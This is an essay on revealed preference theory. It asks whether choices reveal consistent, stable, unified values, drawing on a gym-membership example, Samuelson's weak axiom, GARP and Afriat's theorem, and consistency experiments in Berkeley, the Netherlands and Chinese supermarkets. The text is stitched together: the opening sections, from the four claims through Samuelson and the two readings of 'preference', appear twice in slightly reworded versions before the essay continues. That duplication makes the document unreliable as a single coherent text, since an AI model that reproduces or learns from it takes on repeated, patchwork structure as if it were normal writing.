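# Do People's Choices Reveal One Stable Set of Values? Evidence from Divided and Intuitive Judgement

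## The claim that choices reveal one set of values

Revealed preference is a method for working out what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, an economist using this method infers that she prefers tea to coffee. Economists use such inferences to forecast demand and judge policies, and engineers make similar inferences when they train software on people's clicks and ratings. Both groups often also take a person's preferences as a guide to her values, meaning the things she cares about and treats as reasons for choosing, such as health or honesty.

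That step is harder with someone like Nora, a hypothetical but ordinary gym member. In January she signs a contract at $80 a month. She goes a few times in February and then stops, but the club keeps charging her card and renewing the contract every month. Signing up suggests that she ranks exercise high, but spending her evenings on the sofa suggests that she ranks it low, and the renewals seem to suggest that she ranks it high.

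In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came about 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit, and four in five of them would have saved money that way. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid the club.

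Anyone who wants to read Nora's values off her conduct needs four claims about her to be true:

- Consistency: the choices in a set could all have come from one ranking of the options.
- Stability: she ranks the same options the same way on different occasions.
- Unity: one set of values lies behind her choices, not several competing ones.
- Expression: when she chooses, she acts on those values, and not on a slip or an oversight.

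Each of the four can fail while the others hold. They are easy to mistake for one claim because, with tea and coffee, all four usually hold together.

Suppose Nora picks the cheaper of two gyms unless it is more than a kilometre farther away. Gym A is 1 km away and costs $90, B is 1.6 km away and costs $80, and C is 2.2 km away and costs $70. She picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. No ranking fits all three choices, so they are inconsistent. Yet she would make the same choices every week, she cares about money and travel throughout, and she has a sensible reason for each pick.

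Or suppose that in January she chooses exercise over films whenever the two compete, and by June, after a real change of heart, she chooses films just as reliably. Each month's choices fit a ranking and express what she cares about that month, but the ranking is not stable. An observer who pooled the two months would also find her choices inconsistent, but only because he assumed that one ranking covered both.

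Unity is harder to define. Nora is divided if she has two outlooks, say an ambitious one in the morning and an indulgent one in the evening, and no settled view of how to weigh them against each other. Wanting both health and rest does not make her divided, since she may have one settled view of how much rest a given gain in health is worth. If all her recorded choices happen after seven in the evening, they may be consistent and stable, and they express values of hers, but only those of her evening outlook.

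Her steady payments to the club don't express what she cares about, because the club debits her card and she never looks at the statement.

Nora's choices, as described so far, do not violate consistency. In January she chose a membership over a pass, and on a Tuesday in March she chose the sofa over the treadmill. These were choices between different options, so a single ranking can include both. They show a failure of some kind only if we add assumptions about what she expected when she signed up.

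### Samuelson's proposal

Economists had good reasons to leave such matters out. Earlier theorists had explained demand by utility, which many saw as a quantity of satisfaction, but nobody knew how to measure it. By the 1930s Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had reduced utility to a ranking without amounts. Paul Samuelson objected that even a ranking in someone's head could not be observed. In 1938 he proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Although nobody can inspect another person's satisfaction, anyone with her receipts can see what she bought and what else she could have afforded.

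He replaced utility with a restriction on purchases, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle *x* on a day when she could have afforded bundle *y*, then she does not buy *y* on a day when she could have afforded *x*. In symbols, write *p·x* for the cost of *x* at prices *p*. If she buys *x* at prices *p* and *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y* at any prices *q* at which she buys *y*. The axiom does not refer to feelings, but it compares purchases from different days and so assumes that her preferences are stable between them. A shopper who breaks it may be inconsistent or may have changed her mind.

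*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how a programme meant to abolish utility ended up producing the tools for computing it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's axiom so that it implied everything about demand that the theory of rankings did. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases, and economists now apply the matching test, called GARP, to shopping data. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind.

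### Two readings of "preference"

The dispute he started is still open. It concerns what an economist means by writing that Nora prefers *x* to *y*. On the behavioural reading, the sentence summarizes what she does or would do. On the mental reading, it describes a state of her mind that helps cause what she does.

The best-known recent defence of the behavioural reading is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), a critique of the enthusiasm for bringing brain science into economics. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) find three theses in it: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. None of these theses requires people to maximize anything in their heads. Benhabib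 and Bisin (2008), who want economists to study mental processes, concede in *Choice and Process* that failing to find a maximizing process in the brain would be no reason to reject the standard theory of choice.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, is the most persistent defender of the mental reading. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) takes a preference to be a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she regards as relevant to the choice, including her moral commitments. The ranking need not follow her own interests, since a voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while knowing that the result will make no difference to her life. Hausman thinks economists already use this concept, even if they describe it differently, because their models make five assumptions about a person's preferences. She can compare any two options; she never ranks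 A above B, B above C and C above A; her comparisons do not depend on what other options are available; they stay the same during the period under study; and she chooses the option she ranks highest among those she knows she can get. He does not think real people meet these assumptions. He writes that a complete ranking of this kind would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement", and he regards the assumptions as an idealization that is tolerable when the options are few and familiar, as when someone picks a car from a short list.

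Philosophers have raised two objections to the behavioural reading, and Beck endorses both. The first is that if "Nora prefers the sofa" only means that she chooses it, then saying she chose it because she prefers it explains nothing. The second concerns belief and is discussed below. Dietrich and List add that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content: archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived.

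Johanna Thoma, whose arguments Beck reports and rejects, defends the behavioural reading on the grounds that a theory that doesn't describe mental processes applies to choosers of every kind and doesn't depend on what psychologists discover. Beck answers that a mental reading can have the same benefits if it identifies a preference by its role in producing choices and leaves open how the brain fills that role. That seems right to me, though it removes a motive for the behavioural reading without refuting it.

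## The claim that choices reveal one set of values

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same price, an economist using this method infers that she prefers tea to coffee. Economists use such inferences to forecast demand and judge policies, and engineers make similar ones when they train software on people's clicks and ratings. Both groups often also take a person's preferences as a guide to her values, meaning the things she cares about and treats as reasons for choosing, such as health or honesty.

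It is harder to infer one set of values from the choices of someone like Nora, an imaginary but ordinary gym member. In January she signs a contract at $80 a month. She goes a few times in February and then stops, but every month the club charges her card and renews the contract. Signing the contract suggests that she ranks exercise high, and so do the renewals, it seems, but her evenings on the sofa suggest that she ranks it low.

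Many people are like Nora. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month and paid over $17 a visit. Four in five of them would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes at $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, these monthly members lost an average of about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid.

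Anyone who wants to read Nora's values off her conduct needs four claims about her to be true:

- Consistency: the choices in a set could all have come from one ranking of the options.
- Stability: she ranks the same options the same way on different occasions.
- Unity: one set of values lies behind her choices, not several competing ones.
- Expression: when she chooses, she acts on those values, and not on a slip or an oversight.

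Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold. They are easy to mistake for one claim because all four usually hold together with tea and coffee.

Suppose Nora compares gyms two at a time and takes the cheaper one unless it is more than a kilometre farther away. Gym A is 1 km away and costs $90, B is 1.6 km away and costs $80, and C is 2.2 km away and costs $70. She picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices are inconsistent because they run in a circle, so no ranking fits all three. Yet she would give the same answers every week, cares about the same two things throughout (money and travel), and has a sensible reason for each pick.

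Or suppose that in January she chooses exercise over films whenever the two compete, and by June, after a real change of heart, she chooses films just as reliably. Each month's choices fit a ranking and express what she cares about that month, but the ranking is not stable. An observer who pooled the two months would also find an inconsistency, though only because he assumed that her ranking had not changed.

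Unity is harder to pin down. Nora can want both health and rest without being divided, if she has one settled view of how much rest a given gain in health is worth. She is divided if she has two outlooks, say an ambitious one in the morning and an indulgent one in the evening, and no settled view of how to weigh one against the other. If an observer sees only what she does after seven o'clock, her choices may look consistent and stable even though they express only one of those outlooks.

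Her payments to the club are steady, but they do not express what she cares about. The club debits her card, and she never looks at the statement.

Strictly speaking, though, Nora's choices so far are consistent. In January she chose a membership over a pass, and on a Tuesday in March she chose the sofa over the treadmill. The options were different each time, so one ranking can fit both choices. The apparent conflict is a failure only if we add assumptions about what she expected when she signed.

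### Samuelson's proposal

Economists had good reasons to leave such matters out. Earlier theorists had explained demand by utility, which many of them understood as a quantity of satisfaction, but nobody knew how to measure it. By the 1930s Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had reduced utility to a ranking. Paul Samuelson thought economists should do without even the ranking, because it was also unobservable. In 1938 he proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Unlike satisfaction, purchases can be observed, and receipts and prices show what a person bought and what else she could have afforded.

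He replaced utility with a restriction on purchases, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle *x* on a day when she could have afforded a different bundle *y*, then she does not buy *y* on a day when she could have afforded *x*. Let *p·x* be the cost of *x* at prices *p*. If she buys *x* at prices *p* and *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then whenever she buys *y* at some other prices *q*, *q·x* > *q·y*. The axiom doesn't refer to feelings, but it compares purchases from different days and so assumes that the shopper's preferences are stable. A shopper who breaks it may be inconsistent or may have changed her mind.

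The revealed preference programme set out to abolish utility but ended up supplying the tools for computing it, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to recover everything that the theory of rankings implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases, and economists now run the matching test, known as GARP, on shopping data. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind.

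### Two readings of "preference"

He started a dispute, still open, over what an economist means by writing that Nora prefers *x* to *y*. On the behavioural reading, the sentence summarizes what she does or would do. On the mental reading, it describes a state of mind that helps cause what she does.

The best-known modern defence of the behavioural reading is Gul and Pesendorfer's (2005) essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) find three theses in it: economists should test their theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. None of these theses requires people to maximize anything in their heads. Even Benhabib and Bisin (2008), who want economists to study mental processes, concede in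 *Choice and Process* that failing to find a maximizing process in the brain would be no reason to reject the standard theory of choice.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has defended the mental reading for more than twenty years. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defines a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives by everything she regards as relevant to the choice, including her moral commitments. The ranking need not match her own interests. A voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while knowing that the result will make no difference to her life. Hausman thinks that economists already work with this concept, whatever they say about it, because their models assume five things: a person can compare any two options; her comparisons never run in a circle; they do not depend on what else is on offer; they last for the period under study;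 and she takes the option she ranks highest among those she knows she can get. He does not believe that real people fully meet these conditions, but he regards them as a tolerable idealization when the options are few and familiar, as when someone picks a car from a short list.

Philosophers have raised two objections to the behavioural reading, and Beck endorses both. The first concerns belief and is discussed below. The second is that if "Nora prefers the sofa" only means that she chooses it, then her preference can't explain her choice. Dietrich and List also accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived.

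The philosopher Johanna Thoma has replied in defence of the behavioural reading that a theory with no commitments about mental processes applies to every kind of chooser, and that economists can keep it whatever psychologists discover. Beck answers that the mental reading can have these benefits too, if we identify a preference by its role in producing choices and leave open how the brain carries out that role. This answer removes one reason for adopting the behavioural reading but does not refute it.

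These questions matter a great deal to someone who wants to learn Nora's values, though little to someone who forecasts tea sales. On the behavioural reading, only consistency and stability are real questions. Unity adds nothing to them, and expression cannot fail, because there is nothing behind a choice that it could misrepresent. Benhabib and Bisin give an example that is awkward for this reading, in which tourists in Britain look left as they step off the kerb while the traffic comes from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer would treat such mistakes as "subjective constraints", as if the tourist were unable to look right. The model can be written that way, but nobody would conclude that the tourist cares less about staying alive than a Londoner does, because everyone can guess what the tourist believes.

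### What a choice leaves open

Beck argues against the behavioural reading using Thoma's example of how beliefs affect choices. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, having mistaken it for avocado. An observer who goes by the choice alone will conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and will probably mispredict what Sam eats next. The choice fits "likes wasabi and knew what it was" exactly as well as "likes avocado and thought it was avocado".

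More evidence can separate Sam's beliefs from Sam's preferences. One can ask Sam, or offer Sam a bet on what is in the bowl. A bet is itself a choice, so an economist who admits only choices as evidence can still learn something about beliefs. But the bet works only if Sam would rather win money than lose it, which is an assumption about preference. Every starting point requires some assumption of this kind. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists had a fair worry about testability but wrongly took it to rule out subjective states, and that game theory shows the error. A player has to rank outcomes that only her opponent can choose among, so no choice of hers could reveal that ranking.

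Nora's contract looks different once we consider how often she expected to go to the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall, and the gym members among them expected to make an average of 9.5 visits in the coming month. Actual attendance in the club records was about 4.2. The comparison is rough because the people surveyed were not the members in the club records. Still, at 9.5 visits, an $80 fee works out at about $8.40 a visit, which is cheaper than the pass, so the contract was a sensible purchase for a member who expected to go that often, even though the prediction was wrong. DellaVigna and Malmendier say that if they had seen only the contracts and assumed accurate forecasts, they would have concluded that monthly members came at least twice a week.

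The options available can also change what a person believes about each of them. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when the menu is longer. A natural explanation is that he trusts a kitchen with a longer menu to cook a steak properly.

The best-known cases of this kind do not depend on belief. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest facing a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken the first. In another example, a polite guest always avoids the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, but when the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium.

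Both guests break the standard condition for choices from menus. *C*(*A*) denotes what a person picks from menu *A*. Benhabib and Bisin state the condition as follows. If *A*₁ is part of *A*₂, and *C*(*A*₂) is in *A*₁, then *C*(*A*₁) = *C*(*A*₂). This means that removing options a person was not going to pick should not change her choice. A person's choices meet this condition exactly when some ranking always puts her pick above the other available options. The apple guest picks the apple from {nothing, apple, second apple} but picks nothing from {nothing, apple}, so no ranking of those three items fits her choices.

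Yet she is not confused. Her critics can make her choices consistent by describing the options more fully, so that "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different things. Hausman does the same for someone who wants bread at breakfast only if there is butter. But it is hard to know how much detail to include. Whether Nora prefers the gym to the sofa tonight depends on her dinner, her knee, the rain and tomorrow's meeting, and Hausman accepts that, strictly speaking, the things she ranks must be whole states of the world. If every evening is a different option, however, she never faces the same options twice, and nothing she does could count as inconsistent.

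So somebody has to decide which differences matter, and they can't do so from the choices alone. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His conclusion seems hard to avoid. Tests of consistency still have some value, but the tester has to decide beforehand how to describe the options, and defend that description.

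### What would count as evidence against each claim

Evidence against consistency would be a set of choices that no ranking fits, made by a person who understood the options and chose quickly enough that a change of mind is unlikely. One or two inconsistent choices may be mistakes, so the tester also needs to know roughly how often a careless but consistent person would make them. Changing the wording gives a sharper test. If someone reverses her choice when the experimenter rewords the question, and agrees afterwards that both versions describe the same options, the reversal can no longer be reconciled with a single ranking by describing the options as different.

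Testing whether values are stable requires asking the same people the same question on two occasions. Comparing group averages is not enough, because an average can stay the same even if half the group swaps answers with the other half. A person may also choose differently without changing how she ranks her options. After a pay cut, for example, Nora may stop going to the gym even though she ranks it as high as ever.

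Unity is the hardest of the four to test. Any behaviour will fit if a person is allowed enough rankings, one for each menu if necessary, so it proves little that two rankings fit better than one. Benhabib and Bisin describe a more telling pattern, in which a person's choices depend on an emotional state that the observer cannot see. Her choices may look inconsistent when taken together but be orderly within each state. An experimenter who names the state in advance (anger, hurry, hunger) and finds two orderly patterns has some evidence of division, though a single set of values might still produce both. Thoma's coffee drinker has coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea before an important meeting because she wants steady nerves. She has two patterns of choice and no inner conflict. Two patterns count against unity only if they rest on different views of what matters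 and the person has no further view about when each should prevail.

To test whether choices express values, we can look for choices that depend on something the chooser does not regard as a reason. Regret by itself is weak evidence, because people also regret good decisions that turned out badly. The health clubs provide better evidence. Their annual contract lapsed after twelve months unless the member signed again, whereas the monthly contract continued until she cancelled. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year, even though annual members went slightly more often in the early months. The monthly members who did leave let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and their cancellation. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, but grant that pressure from sales staff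 could account for most of their findings. On either explanation, Nora's renewals are poor evidence that she values the gym.

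## Budget experiments and shopping records

Consistency is the easiest of the four claims to test, because economists can tell from prices and quantities alone whether a list of purchases could have come from one ranking. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a month, all of it on meat and vegetables. In May, meat costs $2 a kilo and vegetables cost $1, and she buys 4 kg of meat and 2 kg of vegetables. In June the two prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kg of meat and 4 kg of vegetables.

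In May the June bundle would have cost her only $8, so by passing it up she revealed a preference for the May bundle. But in June the May bundle would have cost her only $8, and she passed that up too. If she prefers more food to less, no single ranking fits both purchases. Her mistake, if it is one, is buying more of each food when it is expensive.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. Let *x*ᵢ be the bundle she buys on occasion *i*, and *p*ᵢ the prices on that occasion. She reveals a direct preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ if *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, meaning she could have afforded *x*ⱼ when she bought *x*ᵢ. Direct preferences can form chains, such as from *x*₁ to *x*₂ and from *x*₂ to *x*₃. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ⱼ·*x*ⱼ, so *x*ᵢ must not have been cheaper than *x*ⱼ when she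 bought *x*ⱼ. Samuelson's weak axiom applies only to pairs of purchases, so a shopper can satisfy it even if her preferences form a cycle of three or more bundles. GARP also permits ties that the weak axiom rules out, since a shopper may be indifferent between two bundles that cost the same.

Afriat's theorem of 1967 connects this condition to utility. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function that ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the shopper could have afforded at the time. It is easy to see that a shopper who maximizes such a function will satisfy GARP, since utility can't fall along a chain and then turn out to be higher at the end than at the start. Afriat's achievement was the converse. He showed that when GARP holds, we can always find a utility level *u* and a positive number *λ* for each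 purchase (roughly, what an extra dollar was worth to her that day) such that, for every pair of purchases,

*u*ⱼ ≤ *u*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ *p*ᵢ·(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ).

He built the utility function from these numbers. For the shopper above, the inequalities require June's utility to be at most May's minus 2*λ*(May), and May's to be at most June's minus 2*λ*(June). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*(May) + *λ*(June)), which is impossible when both *λ* values are positive.

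### Grading a failure

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most people who make enough choices fail it at least once. Economists therefore also measure how badly someone fails, usually with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they count a shopper as preferring *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ only if *x*ⱼ would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what she spent on *x*ᵢ. As *e* falls, fewer preferences are counted and conflicts disappear. Her score is the largest *e* that leaves no conflict.

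At *e* = 0.9, the shopper has an imaginary $9 each month, and the bundle she passed up still costs $8, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8, she has exactly $8, enough to buy the other bundle with nothing left over. GARP then allows her to be indifferent between the two bundles, so the conflict disappears and her efficiency score is 0.8. Economists often take this to mean that she wasted at most 20 percent of her money. However, the score can overstate a shopper's efficiency, because a conflict disappears as soon as one of its links breaks. If she had wasted almost nothing on one of her two choices, she would have scored close to 1 however much she wasted on the other.

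The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, adds up the losses. A trader who can buy at either month's prices could buy the May bundle at June prices for $8 and sell it to the shopper in May for $10, then buy the June bundle at May prices for $8 and sell it to her in June for $10. He would make $4 on the $20 she spends, or 20 percent. A third measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of her choices that one ranking can fit, regardless of the money involved. For this shopper it is one out of two, or 0.5.

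### Budgets on a screen

A score of 0.8 means little until we know what random choices would score. Two of a shopper's purchases can conflict only if she could have afforded each when she made the other, which requires budget lines that cross. If she simply grows richer every year, she can afford all her old bundles but could never have afforded the new ones before, so she will pass the test whatever she buys. In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested simulating people who pick a random point on each budget line and scoring their choices. Most researchers now use this benchmark.

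Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, designed a consistency test that random choosers would almost certainly fail. They recruited 93 students and staff at Berkeley and showed each one 50 budget lines on a computer screen. Prices varied a great deal, so the lines crossed often. Subjects clicked on each line to divide tokens, worth 50 cents each, between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. For about half the subjects the two accounts were equally likely to win, and for the rest one account was twice as likely as the other. At the end the researchers paid each subject for one randomly chosen round.

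Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, who averaged an efficiency score of 0.60. All of them broke GARP, and none scored above 0.95. But when the simulated experiment was cut to 10 choices, 20.2 percent of the random choosers passed GARP and 37.3 percent scored above 0.95. Many earlier experiments had used only about 10 choices.

The real subjects did far better than chance, and 60 of the 93 scored above 0.95. Their attitudes to risk varied widely. One subject split the tokens almost equally every time, which guarantees the same payment whichever account wins, while others took large risks when the price was favourable. Both cautious and bold preferences can satisfy GARP, so people who choose very differently can each be consistent.

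Berkeley students may be unusually good at such puzzles, so Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, took the experiment to the general population of the Netherlands. Two working papers with the same title, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) and Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), describe the results in detail. A sample of 1,182 Dutch adults faced 25 budget lines each, with two equally likely accounts. Their average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for random choosers. About 45 percent scored above 0.95, and 23 percent had no violations at all. (The simulations disagree about how hard it is to pass with 25 choices. In the 2007 paper 4.3 percent of random choosers managed it, but in the 2010 draft none did.)

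People with higher incomes and more education scored a little higher, and people aged 65 and over averaged 0.843, compared with 0.920 for those under 35. Among households with similar income and education, those whose money manager scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. But their main estimate comes from only 517 households, and the correlation could have other causes, even though they controlled for past income and other likely ones. If they are right, someone who chooses consistently between accounts on a screen should also choose consistently in a shop.

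### The same people in the supermarket

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction directly in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They obtained sales records from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China and picked out 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month from January 2019 to December 2020. In the summer of 2021, 1,055 of these customers came to nearby branches for an experiment much like the Berkeley one. Each customer decided 22 times how to divide a budget between two equally likely accounts, with 11 possible splits each time.

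The shop records needed more preparation. For each customer, the researchers added up the kilos of meat and of vegetables she bought each month and averaged the shelf prices of the items she chose. This gave them 24 purchases of two "goods" per customer, which they could test against GARP in the same way.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Average score of random choosers | 0.635 | 0.847 |
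| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| People who beat a shuffled version of their own choices | 77% | 23% |

The two averages in the top row are nearly equal, but they aren't directly comparable. Supermarket prices vary less than prices in an experiment, so even a customer who filled her basket at random would score about 0.85. People in the experiment scored about 84 percent of the way from a random score to a perfect one, compared with about 65 percent for supermarket customers.

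The bottom row comes from a stricter test. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets the same but shuffled how she divided them, so that she might spend July's money in the proportions she had chosen for March. They did this up to 10,000 times per person and counted her as approximately maximizing a utility function if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions scored higher than her real choices. About 77 percent of people met this standard in the experiment, but only about 23 percent did in the shop.

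The other 77 percent of customers do not necessarily shop at random. A customer who spends close to 60 percent of her food money on meat every month has very orderly habits, and a simple utility function fits her choices well. But because her months are so alike, shuffling them changes little, and the shuffled versions will often score as high as the real one. The test can show that a customer's response to prices is no more orderly than chance, but this may be because she doesn't respond to them much.

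The main result is that individual customers' scores in the experiment had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with their scores in the shop. Three other measures of inconsistency, including the money-pump and Houtman–Maks indices, gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. Customers who met the stricter standard in the experiment were no more likely than the others to meet it in the shop.

One possible reason is that people handle risk and food differently. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks in the same format: the risky accounts, dividing money with a stranger, and dividing 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. Customers' scores in the three tasks were moderately correlated, at 0.25 to 0.41. In the shop, scores for different pairs of foods were barely related, and the same customers' scores in different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. So changing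 the kind of good, while keeping the screen and the format, weakens the correlation between scores less than moving from the screen to the shop does.

That pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that consistency involves several skills. Working out an unfamiliar puzzle takes different skills from doing the weekly shopping. Customers who shopped more often had higher scores in the shop but not in the experiment. In the experiment, people improved with practice, from an average of 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

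But the shop records also have problems unrelated to skill. Sen's point about the apple on the fruit plate applies to supermarkets too, since someone has to decide which purchases count as the same good. The researchers counted both pork and beef simply as meat. Reassuringly, their results hardly changed when they looked only at pork and leafy vegetables. A bigger problem is that fewer than 2 percent of the people in the main experiment lived alone. A membership card may record the preferences of a whole family, while only one member took the test. If a son who prefers vegetables comes home for June, the records may break GARP even though nobody in the house is inconsistent. Family size did not predict how well customers scored, so this is probably not the main explanation, but we can't rule it out from the records.

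Preferences may also change with the season. The shopper at the start of this section would break no rule if she liked vegetables more in June than in May. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues scored each customer's spring and autumn purchases separately and then together. Within a single season, the average score was above 0.99. Pooling spring with autumn lowered it by 0.012, whereas pooling two random halves of the same purchases lowered it by 0.009. This difference is statistically clear but tiny. People did buy relatively more vegetables in spring, but seasonal tastes explain very little of the inconsistency in their purchases.

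### Scores that barely separate people

The scores themselves may partly explain the missing correlation. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined how well a person's score on one occasion predicts her score on another. They used eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants, including the Berkeley and Dutch experiments. In their own experiments, people imagined dividing money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates.

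They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from error).

By common standards, reliability below 0.5 is poor and reliability between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate. Among 148 people who made 40 choices twice in one sitting, the reliability of the efficiency score was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen presented the choices. When Nitsch and colleagues brought back 97 of these people about five months later, it was 0.51, so the long gap did not noticeably lower reliability. It was 0.50 in the Dutch experiment and only 0.26 in the Berkeley experiment.

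Reliability can be low because the error is large or because people hardly differ. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. If people's true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.02, reliability is 0.5. If their true scores are spread three times as widely, it rises to 0.9, even though the instrument is no more precise. Similarly, a bathroom scale that can rank the general public by weight would be of little use for ranking jockeys, because their weights are so similar.

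Nitsch and colleagues think consistency scores are unreliable mostly because nearly everyone scores high, which leaves little difference between people to detect. If careless slips were the problem, letting people revise some of their choices should have improved reliability, but it did not. The group's average score also predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as the person's own previous score did. Their remaining argument, that the error is small, is less convincing. They base this on the finding that a person's efficiency scores typically varied by about 15 percent of their average. For a score near 0.9, that is more than 0.1, which is larger than the gaps between most of the groups in the Dutch study. They describe their conclusion as tentative, and that seems right.

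Unreliable scores would lower the correlation that Chen and colleagues found, but probably not to zero. If the experimental score has a reliability of 0.25 to 0.5, and the shop score one of about 0.15 (based on its weak correlation from year to year), then even a perfect relationship between the underlying abilities would produce a correlation of only roughly 0.2 to 0.3. With more than a thousand customers, a correlation of 0.2 would have been easy to detect. So the ability to choose consistently on a screen seems to have little to do with consistency in the shop.

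This makes it hard to treat consistency as a personal trait, like height. The Dutch link between consistency and wealth may still be real, since noise in a score is more likely to hide a relationship than to create one. But among the customers Chen and colleagues studied, neither income nor education predicted the efficiency score in the experiment, so even the simpler Dutch findings may not hold in other countries.

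None of this shows that people's preferences are unstable. An efficiency score measures how well *some* ranking fits a person's choices, but not which ranking it is. Someone who preferred safe bets in January and risky ones in June could score 1 both times, even though her preferences had reversed. Someone whose preferences stayed the same could score 0.98 in January and 0.93 in June because she was tired the second time. And if everyone in a group always scored between 0.97 and 0.98, reliability could be close to zero even though every member was almost perfectly consistent.

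### What a perfect score leaves open

A person can pass GARP without weighing the options. Suppose a subject finds the budget lines confusing and decides to put the same number of tokens in each account every time. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits her choices, and one that does depends only on the smaller of the two possible payments. An economist would conclude that she is extremely afraid of risk, but she may have used the rule only to get through the experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt simple rules because a problem is complex, and that the ranking that fits their choices may then not be the one they really have.

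Such rules seem to be common. Chen and colleagues found that, in rounds where the two prices were nearly equal, about 26 percent of people regularly chose splits close to the middle. Of those who did so with risky accounts, 45 percent also did so when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20 percent of the others. The researchers think it more likely that people carried one habit from one task to the other than that fear of risk and fairness to strangers happen to go together. If a shared habit is the reason, some of the agreement between the tasks comes from their format and is little evidence of what anyone values.

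Subjects can also pass the test by following other rules that waste money. In the Dutch experiment, a subject who put everything into the left-hand account every time would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a person who cares only about that account. But the accounts were equally likely to win, so on the many rounds when the left-hand one was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing the other. Only 29 of the 1,182 subjects were that extreme, but milder versions were widespread. To detect them, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Somebody who cares only about money and the chances of getting it should be equally happy with the mirrored choices, so adding them should barely lower her score, but the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

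The mirror test works because the experimenters know what the accounts are worth. They go beyond testing consistency and assume that people want more money. Researchers can seldom make such an assumption about shopping, since no outsider can say how much meat a family ought to want. They have also applied GARP to generosity and even to moral judgements, where the right answer is still harder for an outsider to know.

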